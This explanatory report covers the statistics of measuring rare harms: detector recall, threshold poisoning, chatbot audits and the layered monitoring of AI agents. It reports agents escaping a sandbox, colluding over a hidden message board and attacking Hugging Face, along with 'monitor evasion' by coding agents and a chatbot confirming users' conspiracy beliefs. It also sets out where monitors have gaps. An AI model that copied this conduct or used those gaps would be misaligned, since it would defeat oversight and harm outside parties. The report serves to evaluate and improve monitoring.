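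*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested how well probes detect malicious prompts from a dataset missing from their training data. Fomin combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, 105,000 prompts in all, and trained the probes on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. The area under the ROC curve was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when he trained on all datasets but one and tested on the one left out. The chance that a randomly chosen harmless prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

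This drop occurred partly because the datasets are easy to tell apart. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, and several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of those was enough to get the label right. But the drop also appeared in datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts. Some of it may reflect attacks that were new to the probe, a weakness that would also matter in use. Prevalence can't explain the drop, because the ROC area doesn't depend on it. Rebalancing the classes didn't eliminate the drop either.

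### Changes in users, models and policies

A detector that did well on last year's conversations may do badly on this year's. In a 2026 competition to classify AI traces as safe or unsafe, one team's fine-tuned language model scored 0.834 on its validation data but 0.448 on the test data, which had a different mix of material. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes how the team switched to two simpler questions, whether the user's request was harmful and whether the AI had refused it. This approach scored 0.66.

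Updating the monitored model can also disrupt a detector. A probe reads the model's internal activity, so an update can change the probe's scores even if the conversations stay the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes that operators leave unchanged after such an update.

An operator can reset the threshold using recent traffic, but harmful conversations in that traffic can push it too high. Suppose the operator wants to flag 1% of harmless conversations and uses 1,000 of them to find the threshold. If 11 harmful conversations with very high scores get into the sample, they fill the whole 1%. The new threshold is then above every harmless conversation's score, and harmful conversations with middling scores also go unflagged. According to the paper's calculation, an attacker would need to add about ten such items to cause this.

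Some teams monitor the distribution of scores for changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested this by inserting real jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safety training) into a stream of other prompts. The monitor detected the change in 17 of 20 tests. The researchers note that they created the change themselves, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would detect gradual change in real traffic.

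The method can also miss attacks that a classifier scores as safe. In the study, one classifier gave some attacks scores of about 0.01, the same as safe text. Rare harm is hard to notice with this method even when it scores high, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of conversations barely changes the overall distribution of scores.

Test results can also mislead when the labels and the filter follow different policies. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested safety filters on cases based on the EU AI Act. Meta's Llama Guard 2 had an average F1 of 0.478, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety had 0.002. Their developers had built the filters for other rules, so these scores mostly measure the difference between definitions of harm. A company that changes its own definition has the same problem with its old labels, so it has to relabel the test set before comparing results.

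### Languages and dialects with few examples

A detector with 90% overall recall can still miss most of the harmful conversations in a small group. Suppose a log contains 1,000 harmful conversations, 950 in English and 50 in other languages. The detector could catch 93% of the English ones but only 33% of the others. A test set with 100 harmful conversations would include only about five in other languages, which is not enough to measure the difference. Oversampling those conversations would make the difference measurable, and weighting the results would correct the overall recall estimate for the oversampling.

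False alarms can also affect some groups more than others. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found substantial racial bias in every dataset it tested. Classifiers trained on these datasets tended to mark tweets as abusive more often when they were in language associated with Black Americans than in language associated with white Americans. The gap tended to persist among tweets containing the same keywords, which makes it less likely that a real difference in abuse explains it.

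*Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) identified two topics that were especially common in tweets labelled abusive, one of them strongly associated with African-American English. If the people who label the test data misread a dialect in the same way as those who label the training data, the resulting false alarms will count as correct detections.

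### Conversations missing from the log

Some conversations never reach the analyst because users opt out of data collection, delete their history or have privacy rights that prevent analysis. Weights can't correct for these gaps because the missing conversations could never be selected.

Suppose users who opt out account for 10% of all conversations but 30% of the harmful ones. If the true rate of harmful conversations is 0.1%, the rate in the remaining log is 0.078%. An analyst who sees only that log can't calculate the true rate, but can show what it would be under different assumptions about the missing conversations. If harm is as common in them as in the log, the overall rate is 0.078%. If it is ten times as common, the overall rate is 0.148%.

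Filters can remove the material an analyst wants to study. Akpinar and colleagues approximated ordinary traffic with WildChat, which its creators had already filtered for toxicity and personal information. The flag rates from that test may therefore be lower than in an unfiltered log.

Akpinar and colleagues also suggest validating detectors on synthetic and outside data so that employees don't have to read users' conversations routinely. This protects privacy, but a company that never reviews its own traffic can't measure a detector's recall on that traffic. It could review a small random sample under strict access rules.

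### How to build a sound test set

The developer finalizes the detector and its threshold, then draws the test sample from a later period. This tests the detector on new events and prevents the developer from tuning it to the test sample. Some users in the later sample will also appear in the training data. Removing them would leave a sample of mostly new users, so it is better to keep them and report recall separately for new and returning users.

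The sample should give every conversation in the log a known chance of selection, with higher chances for conversations that seem likely to be harmful. The developer needs to store each conversation's chance of selection with its label, along with the versions of the detector and the policy. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues judge each post by the policy in effect on the day they measure.

Reviewers should see flagged and unflagged conversations in mixed order, without the scores or the reason each was selected. A reviewer who knows that a detector flagged a conversation may look harder for harm in it. Using the same instructions and reviewers for both groups also prevents differential verification. Akpinar and colleagues blinded their review of the Replika flags, although that sample contained no unflagged replies.

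Even a well-designed random sample will contain few missed cases. In the example, 16,000 labels are enough to estimate prevalence to within 20%. Neyman allocation would assign about 12,300 of them to unflagged conversations, which would include between one and two missed cases on average. Finding none would put estimated recall at 100%, and finding three would put it at about 79%.

The developer therefore also needs harmful examples from other sources, such as user complaints, attacks written by testers and past incidents. The developer doesn't know how likely each of these examples was to be selected, so they can't be used to estimate prevalence or overall recall. Recall on each source is still useful if the developer reports it separately. A detector that catches 95% of the testers' attacks but 60% of the harmful conversations behind user complaints needs more training on the kinds of harm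 users complain about, and pooling the two sources would hide this gap.

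## What audits of real conversations found

Anthropic, Slingshot AI and OpenAI have each published rates of rare problems in users' conversations with their chatbots. Nobody knows the true number of cases in a real log, so these rates depend on the sampling, the labels and the search for missed cases. Privacy makes this work harder because employees usually can't read the conversations freely.

### How Anthropic rated 1.5 million conversations

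Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. They call this disempowerment. A transcript rarely shows what a user went on to believe or do, so they rated each conversation's potential for disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. In one group of severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that family members, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them.

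The researchers used Clio, an analysis tool from 2024 that lets researchers study conversations in bulk without reading them. Language models score each conversation and write a short description of the relevant behaviour. Clio groups similar descriptions into clusters, and a language model summarises each cluster without quoting anyone at length. The researchers see only the rates and summaries.

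The sample was 1,499,397 random conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. To save computation, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. It also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers don't think Claude should empower such users. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample, which a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated in full.

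The table gives the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study, with approximate counts calculated from them.

| Potential for | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1,140 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

With 1,140 cases of severe reality distortion, the 95% interval extends about 6% above and below the estimate. It accounts for sampling error but not for rating errors, which could be much larger.

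### How false positives could affect Anthropic's rates

Severe reality distortion is so rare that a false positive rate of about 0.04% would account for half of the reported cases. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, that is about 570 wrongly rated severe.

The screen makes this less likely than it sounds, because only conversations that pass it can become false positives. All 570 errors would have to come from the 110,233 that passed, so the judge would have to rate about 0.5% of them severe by mistake. An error rate that low is still hard to rule out. By the rule of three, people would have to read nearly 600 non-severe conversations that passed the screen and find that the judge had rated none of them severe.

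Sharma and colleagues checked the judge on 50 conversations. One person rated each conversation on seven scales, three for types of disempowerment and four for related factors such as the user's vulnerability. The judge's ratings matched the human ratings exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The conversations came from user feedback and deliberately included many that an earlier classifier had rated severe. The sample is useful for checking whether the judge applies the scales correctly, but it is far too small to measure a false positive rate of 0.5%.

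Agreement within one level is also a weak check on the rate of severe cases, because a moderate conversation rated as severe counts as agreement. Moderate reality distortion is over five times as common as severe. If the judge rated about one in twelve truly moderate conversations as severe, half of the conversations it rated severe would be errors. The judge could also miss severe cases by rating them too low, and the published agreement figures don't show which kind of error was more common.

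The boundary between the two levels is also unclear. Anthropic says that if a user fears they have a rare disease, confirming this self-diagnosis without caveats would count as severe. But the judge's instructions list a similar case as moderate, in which Claude repeatedly encourages a user's belief that they have ADHD.

The cluster summaries directly show false positives on another scale, "authority projection", which was supposed to capture users who treat Claude as a superior. Among 539 conversations rated moderate or severe, the second most common pattern was the opposite, with users making Claude address them as "Master" or act as a servant. One severe cluster included 15 to 20 conversations with comments such as "Problem solved, my master" in code or in Claude's replies. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this as a classifier error. It shows that misreadings can make up a large part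 of a rare category, though not how often the judge misread reality distortion.

The researchers also looked for signs that users had acted on a distorted belief or regretted following Claude's advice. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, about 720 in the sample. They suggest this is probably a lower bound because many users never come back to report what happened, but that holds only if missed cases outnumber false positives. They ran the classifier for these signs on the roughly 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion, so wrongly flagging 5% of them would produce half of the 720. They had refined the classifier on only a handful of real examples, too few to rule out a 5% error rate.

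These uncertainties grow when the rates are scaled up. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe reality distortion, but they warn that their method doesn't give high-precision estimates. If half of the severe ratings were false positives, the number would be 38,000.

The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where disempowerment was very rare. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for it. If the number of coding conversations doubled and nothing else changed, the overall rate would fall by more than a quarter, even though the same number of people would be affected.

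### What the screen could have missed

To test the screen, Sharma and colleagues applied it and the full ratings to 5,000 conversations from user feedback. The screen removed 12% of the conversations that the judge rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. If it missed the same share of severe reality distortion in the main sample, the true rate would be about 0.086% instead of 0.076%.

That correction is small, but the test conversations were quite different from ordinary ones. The screen passed 21.6% of them, nearly three times the share it passed in the main sample. Missed cases could therefore be either more common or less common in ordinary conversations than the test suggests.

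The judge also supplied the labels for this test. A conversation that both models misclassified as harmless doesn't count as a miss, so the screen could look better than it is. It could also look worse, because if the judge wrongly rated a harmless conversation as severe, the screen's correct removal of it counts as a miss.

A more direct check would be to rate a random sample of the roughly 1.39 million conversations that the screen removed from the main sample. If 5,000 of them contained no severe reality distortion, the upper limit from the rule of three would still be about 830 missed cases, compared with the 1,140 found. If 50,000 contained none, the limit would fall to about 83. A language model could rate the conversations without anyone reading them, but the result would still depend on the model's accuracy.

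The researchers used feedback conversations for these checks partly for privacy reasons. Users who press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button share the full conversation with Anthropic, which gives researchers permission to read it. However, these conversations aren't a random sample.

### Why the trend may reflect who gives feedback

The same problem affects the study's most worrying finding, that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues measured the trend in over 500,000 feedback conversations.

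A change in which conversations people rate could produce this trend even if Claude's behaviour stayed the same. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations in a month. Of these, 200 have disempowerment potential, and 6,000 contain complaints that Claude failed at a task. A better model then halves the number of complaints, so users rate only 7,000 conversations. The same 200 now make up 2.9% of rated conversations instead of 2%, which raises the measured rate by over 40%.

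Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility. They also checked whether users had simply moved towards riskier topics, and found that disempowerment potential had increased within those topics too. A change of topics therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the selection problem can also occur within a topic. For example, users who ask for relationship advice may also complain about replies that ignored an instruction. If there were fewer such complaints, disempowering conversations would make up a larger share of the conversations that remain.

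Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. If satisfied users became more likely to leave feedback, these conversations would probably become more common in the data.

The increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the new models may have contributed. But it happened gradually over several months, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause.

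Anthropic could measure the trend better by rating a random sample of conversations every month, then deleting the conversations and keeping the counts. The December 2025 sample could be the first in the series. Anthropic would have to keep the judge and its instructions the same, or rate some conversations with both the old and new versions before switching.

### How Slingshot AI found three failures in 20,000 sessions

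In the audit of Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash, people checked many of the labels, but there were few cases to count.

Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can recommend a crisis line in its reply, and a separate classifier can display a banner with crisis resources. A session with a user at risk of suicide or self-injury counted as a failure only if neither happened.

Stamatis and colleagues drew 10,000 random sessions from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, then ran a language-model judge four times on each session. Two psychologists read the sessions that the judge flagged but the classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements.

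| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags needed | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Sessions flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as at risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Given crisis resources by the chatbot | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| Failures | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The judge flagged 576 sessions in September but only 224 in December, after the researchers raised the threshold because the clinicians couldn't keep up with the false alarms. With the December threshold, it would have flagged 258 sessions in September. The fall from 576 to 224 therefore doesn't mean that fewer users were at risk in December.

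The higher threshold used in December probably missed few failures. In September, none of the 318 sessions with only one or two flags was a failure. All three failures had at least three flags, so the December threshold would also have caught them. But the drop from three failures to none isn't strong evidence of improvement. If the failure rate had stayed the same, there would have been a one-in-four chance of all three falling in the same month.

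All three failures involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but didn't provide a hotline. In the third, Ash calmed the user down without mentioning crisis resources, and the user later left positive feedback about the conversation.

### Why 0.38% isn't the failure rate for users at risk

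Stamatis and colleagues define the failure rate as a share of the sessions that clinicians confirmed as at-risk, but the 0.38% they report is a share of all 800 sessions that were flagged. Many of the flagged sessions were false alarms. Of the 344 that clinicians read, 264 contained no suicidal thoughts or self-injury.

Using the 80 confirmed sessions as the denominator gives 3.8%, ten times the reported figure. This is probably too high for Ash as a whole, because the classifier had missed all 80. Clinicians didn't read the 456 sessions that it caught, so nobody knows how many of those users were at risk. If all of them were, the denominator would be 536 and the failure rate 0.6%. The known failures are therefore between 0.6% and 3.8% of the at-risk sessions that the judge flagged.

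Clinicians could read a random sample of those 456 sessions, which would narrow this range. They would learn how many at-risk users the safeguards had handled correctly, but they wouldn't be looking for failures, since these users had already received a banner.

### What a blinded review of 600 sessions can rule out

The judge could have missed some failures, which is the problem of partial verification. To check, the researchers drew 600 random sessions from the 20,000, including unflagged ones, and clinicians read them without seeing the judge's or the classifier's output. This is a much better check than testing one model against another.

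The clinicians found six at-risk sessions among the 600, or 1%. The chatbot had supplied crisis resources in all six, and the judge had flagged all six at the December threshold. The judge had also flagged five of the other 594 sessions.

With no failures in a sample of 600 drawn from all sessions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/600, or 0.50%. Stamatis and colleagues note that this is of the same order of magnitude as the 0.38% from the main audit, but the similarity is a coincidence. The 0.38% is three observed failures divided by 800 flagged sessions, while the 3 in 3/600 is a constant in the formula. The three known failures make up 0.015% of all sessions, about 1/33 of the upper limit.

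An upper limit of 0.50% is not very reassuring if few users were at risk. Across 20,000 sessions, it allows up to 100 failures. If 1% of those sessions were at risk, a failure could have occurred in only about 200, so Ash could have failed in half of them without exceeding the limit.

The result is similar for the six at-risk sessions alone. Ash failed in none of them, but the 95% interval for its failure rate in such sessions runs from zero to about 46%, as wide as the interval for a detector that catches six of six harmful conversations. Lowering the upper limit to about 5% would require around 60 at-risk sessions with no failures, and clinicians would need to review about 6,000 random sessions to find that many.

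The main audit suggests that the real failure rate is much lower than 46%, provided the judge catches most failures. The judge caught all six at-risk sessions, but six is a small sample, so its recall could be as low as 54%. Dividing the three failures by 0.54 gives about 5.5, so Stamatis and colleagues estimate between 3 and 5.5 failures in the 20,000 sessions.

This assumes that the judge detects failures as easily as it does other at-risk sessions. A message ambiguous enough to make the chatbot fail may also make the judge miss the failure. The six sessions can't show whether this happens, because none was a failure.

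The judge's instructions could also have caused it to miss cases. They ruled out flagging most users who explicitly denied that they would act on their thoughts, unless there was evidence of planning. One line described the session as "NOT flagged by the SI detection system" (SI stands for suicidal ideation), although the judge also rated sessions that the classifier had flagged. This line might have made the judge less likely to flag a session. The clinicians in the blinded review used the main audit's definition of risk, so they could catch mistakes in applying it but not cases it left out.

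The review also allows a rough estimate of how many at-risk sessions the separate classifier missed. Clinicians confirmed 80 that it hadn't caught, which is about 40% if about 200 of the 20,000 sessions were at risk. The estimate of 200 comes from only six cases, so the share missed could be as low as a fifth. Either way, the chatbot's own replies prevented most of the failures that would have occurred if Ash had relied on the classifier alone.

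The results apply only to users who had agreed to share their data for research, and who may be more or less distressed than other users. Sessions also needed at least three messages, which excluded anyone who left after the first reply. A reply can include a hotline number and still be a poor response, and Stamatis and colleagues warn against judging safety only by whether the number is there.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

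In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It estimated that 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same percentage showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group, so the three numbers can't be added together.

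OpenAI calls these figures an initial analysis. It says the conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly. It also warns that the estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change, and that later measurements may not be directly comparable with these.

In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations it examined, how it chose them, or what its detector's recall and false positive rate were. It gives no confidence intervals and doesn't say whether it corrected the published rates for false positives.

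False positives matter more for the user figures because each user sends many messages. Suppose the average user sends 50 messages a week, and the detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000. Those errors would make up only a tenth of the 0.01% of messages that OpenAI reported for psychosis or mania. But they would be spread across many users, so about 0.05% of users would have at least one in a given week. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, false positives would make up most of the 0.07% of users that OpenAI reported.

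Missed cases could push the estimates the other way, so the published figures can't be treated as either an upper or a lower limit.

OpenAI also reports improvements on deliberately difficult mental-health test conversations. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built these new tests around cases that its existing models didn't yet handle well, so the size of an improvement depends on which conversations the tests include and which models OpenAI compares.

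For mental-health conversations, the share of responses that didn't fully meet OpenAI's standards fell 89% on an automated test, from 73% to 8%. OpenAI estimates that it fell 65% in challenging conversations in actual use. When clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, they found 39% fewer undesirable responses. All three results show improvement, but none gives the rate of bad responses in ordinary conversations.

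### Comparing the three audits

| | Sharma and colleagues | Stamatis and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Conversation | Session | Weekly user or message |
| Event | Potential for disempowerment | No crisis resources for a user at risk | Signs of distress or attachment |
| Sampling | Random, one week | Random, two months, users who opted in | Not published |
| Labeller | Language model | Language model, then clinicians | Not published for the prevalence estimates |
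| Check on missed cases | 5,000 feedback conversations, labelled by a model | 600 random sessions, labelled by clinicians | Not published |

These differences make it misleading to rank the products by their published rates. Clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 1% of the random Ash sessions. Claude's judge flagged severe vulnerability in about 0.3% of conversations, and OpenAI found explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent among 0.15% of weekly users. People use Ash for mental-health support, so more of its users are likely to be in distress. Severe vulnerability also includes other crises, such as domestic abuse, which OpenAI's figure excludes.

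The units differ too. If ChatGPT users averaged ten conversations a week, and each affected user showed signs of suicidal planning in one of them, 0.15% of users would correspond to 0.015% of conversations.

Slingshot AI would learn most from having clinicians read more at-risk sessions, because its main uncertainty comes from having so few. Anthropic already has enough conversations and would learn more from having people check several hundred of the judge's ratings, using conversations users agreed to share. OpenAI could publish its sample sizes and error rates without revealing any conversations, and outsiders could then calculate how much of its 0.07% might be false positives.

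## What monitoring of AI agents and incident reports show

The chatbot audits covered conversations that a clinician could read in a few minutes, but an agent can work on one task for days and leave a log of millions of words. Companies monitor agents mainly to stop misbehaviour as it happens, so a monitor fails if it misses the event or raises the alarm too late.

### What changes when the log comes from agents

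Longer runs are more likely to trigger false alarms. If a monitor checks each step separately and flags one in 10,000 harmless steps, a run of 2,000 harmless steps has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

Checking each step separately also misses harm that is spread over many steps. In its July 2026 account of a long-running model, OpenAI warns that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. The company then built a monitor that reads the run as it develops and can pause it until the user has reviewed it.

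Some events may happen only once. If a company sees one serious incident in a year, the 95% interval for the yearly average runs from about one in 40 years to more than five a year. That range assumes a constant rate, but the rate may change because companies replace their models every few months. For such events, it is more useful to ask who noticed, how long it took them, and what else the same people and tools would have caught.

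It is also harder to decide what counts as one event when agents work together. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. They shared tools and gave one another instructions, so in a rate estimate they are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its employees use. An AI judge, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews everything an agent saw and did, including the agent's reasoning. Over five months, it monitored tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level.

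If there were 20 million runs, the moderate alerts came from about one run in 20,000. By the rule of three, the absence of top-level alerts puts an upper limit of about one in seven million on the rate of such alerts. If the judge catches only half of the most serious events, the limit on the rate of the events themselves is twice as high. If the judge never detects some kind of misconduct, the absence of alerts puts no limit on how common it is, however many runs are monitored. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed.

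Harmful events can also go undetected in traffic that isn't monitored. OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that the rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. For 20 million runs, the remaining 0.1% would be 20,000 runs, and runs in unusual set-ups may go wrong more often. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, a later outside test found that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

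*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used judges to check 8,600 real transcripts, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat. The judges flagged severe "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. That is nearly 400 times the rate of moderate alerts at OpenAI, if OpenAI had 20 million runs. The two rates cover different agents and use different definitions and units, so they can't show whose agents behave worse. If the judges wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions, about half of the flagged sessions would be false positives.

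### Why agreement with employee reports proves little

OpenAI also said that its monitor had caught everything employees had reported. Whether this means a recall of 100% depends on how the employees noticed those cases.

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a tenth of all the fish. For a log, let $n_1$ be the number of harmful runs the monitor caught, $n_2$ the number employees reported and $m$ the number in both groups. The estimated total is

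$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

and $m/n_2$ estimates the monitor's recall. If the monitor caught all the reported runs, $m$ equals $n_2$. The estimated total is then just the number the monitor caught, as if it had missed nothing.

The method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that employees are as likely to report a run the monitor catches as one it misses. The next table shows a hypothetical log in which this assumption fails because some misconduct is obvious and some is subtle.

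| | Conspicuous | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Caught by the monitor | 200 | 240 | 440 |
| Reported by employees | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| In both groups | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Capture-recapture gives 440 × 20/20, or 440 harmful runs, and a recall of 100%. There are really 1,000, and the monitor's recall is 44%.

More generally, suppose the monitor catches harmful run $i$ with probability $a_i$ and employees report it with probability $b_i$. If the two detections don't otherwise affect each other, the estimate is roughly

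$$\hat N \approx N\times\frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{\overline{ab}}$$

where the bars are averages over all $N$ harmful runs. The fraction is 1 if the two probabilities are unrelated. When the same runs are easy for both sources, the fraction is below 1 and the estimate is too low. If employees mostly reported problems in set-ups that the monitor reads poorly, the estimate would be too high.

At OpenAI, an underestimate is more likely, because both a person and a judge can easily notice an agent that deletes the wrong folder or announces that it is working around a restriction. Having few reports also makes the estimate imprecise. Even if the sources were independent and the monitor had caught all of ten reported incidents, its recall could be anywhere from 69% to 100%.

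A second source would be more useful if it detected misconduct in a different way. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown failures from how users respond. A user's complaint can point to a failure that a monitor's instructions don't mention, but users can't complain about failures they don't notice.

### OpenAI's layered system of October 2026

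On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described a larger system that reads agent activity in stages, with cheap checks first and expensive ones later. NDTV Profit and Diario TI both summarise its four layers:

- Layer 0 consists of probes that scan the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms.
- Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
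- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the run's whole history and run code to check what happened.
- Layer 3, used for sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

An event has to get through every layer to reach a person, so the system's recall is a product:

$$R = r_0 \times r_1 \times r_2 \times r_3$$

Each $r$ is the share of harmful events that a layer passes on, out of those that reach it. OpenAI has not published these rates, according to Diario TI. The table uses invented rates for a log of a million runs, 1,000 of them harmful.

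| Layer | Harmful runs passed on | Harmless runs passed on | Harmful runs left | Harmless runs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 95% | 10% | 950 | 99,900 |
| Reviewing model | 90% | 5% | 855 | 4,995 |
| Investigating agent | 90% | 5% | 770 | 250 |
| Check against other records | 95% | 20% | 731 | 50 |

The layers remove false alarms well, and 94% of the runs that reach a person are harmful. But recall has fallen to 73%, even though no single layer misses more than 10% of the harmful runs it receives.

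Testing each layer separately on the same set of cases doesn't give the rates this formula needs. If four layers each miss 10% of the cases, all four catch 66% of them when their misses are unrelated, but 90% when they miss the same ones. A company therefore has to run test cases through the whole system.

OpenAI sends frontier reinforcement learning runs (the training of its most advanced models) and the internal traffic of its coding agent Codex directly to the reviewing model, without screening them with the probes first. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. At the rates in the table, recall for this traffic would be 77%, but the larger model would have to read all of it.

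### What the random 5% can find

OpenAI sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. According to Diario TI, the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

If the probes miss $k$ events and each one separately has a 5% chance of review, the chance that at least one gets reviewed is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

If there are 20 missed events, the check has a 64% chance of finding at least one. The chance is 5% for a single event, so the check is almost useless against something that happens once. It takes 59 missed events for the chance to reach 95%.

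These figures assume that the later layers detect every event they receive. At the rates in the table, they would detect 77%, which lowers the chance of finding at least one of 20 events to 54%. The figures also assume that each event is selected separately. If one agent takes 20 harmful actions in a run and the system selects whole runs, the chance that any of them gets reviewed is 5%.

In the example, the random check would add about 45,000 runs to the 101,000 that the probes flag for the reviewing model, and it would find only about two more harmful runs. The check is still worth having to estimate how many harmful runs the probes miss, because each one it finds represents about 20 that they missed.

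But the check covers only the probes' mistakes. In the example, the reviewing model wrongly clears 95 harmful runs, nearly twice the 50 that the probes miss. OpenAI could measure these errors by also sending investigators a random sample of the runs that the reviewing model clears.

High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes when paging is on. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for all traffic. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at night. Other paging is limited to working hours, and it is off for internal Codex traffic.

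### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left messages for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and used flaws in it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

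The table follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Who or what noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access during training | Leaders handling the July alert were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious network scanning | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
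| 5 July | A monitoring alert followed an outage of Artifactory | OpenAI took the service offline and fixed known flaws, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's access rights | OpenAI stopped the tests and on 20 July connected them to the break-in |

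The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI took at least a week to learn that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had already detected the attack with the help of AI, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*. The alert on 19 July came from later activity on OpenAI's own systems that was not part of the attack, so OpenAI would not have had that alert if the agents had stopped on 13 July.

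OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had used its misbehaviour monitors on many frontier training runs and most internal coding, but not on the evaluations in which the incident took place. The monitors' recall on those evaluations was therefore zero, regardless of how well they worked on coding traffic.

The earlier warnings show a different weakness, in how people responded to them. People or security tools noticed related activity three times before the attack, and each time the tests or training continued or soon resumed. In the layered example, if responders stopped only half of the harmful runs that reached them, the share of harmful runs stopped would fall from 73% to 37%. A record of which alerts led to action would show this drop, which a test of the monitor alone would miss.

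### What the logs showed afterwards

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

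The share of agents that joined depends on which agents an analyst counts:

| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| 533 that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack | Over 90% |
| Roughly 1,200 that used the board at any time | About 58% |
| Tens of thousands launched in the tests | At most about 3.5% |

The last figure is based on an assumed minimum of 20,000 agents. The higher figures are useful for studying how agents influence one another, but none of the three is an estimate of how often an agent in ordinary use would attack a company.

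The investigators' first set of transcripts could have overstated the share of the board's users that joined the attack. OpenAI had chosen these transcripts, about 285 in total, by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. Agents that used the board but never joined the attack were less likely to match. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a search for the board itself, which are a much better basis for estimating that share.

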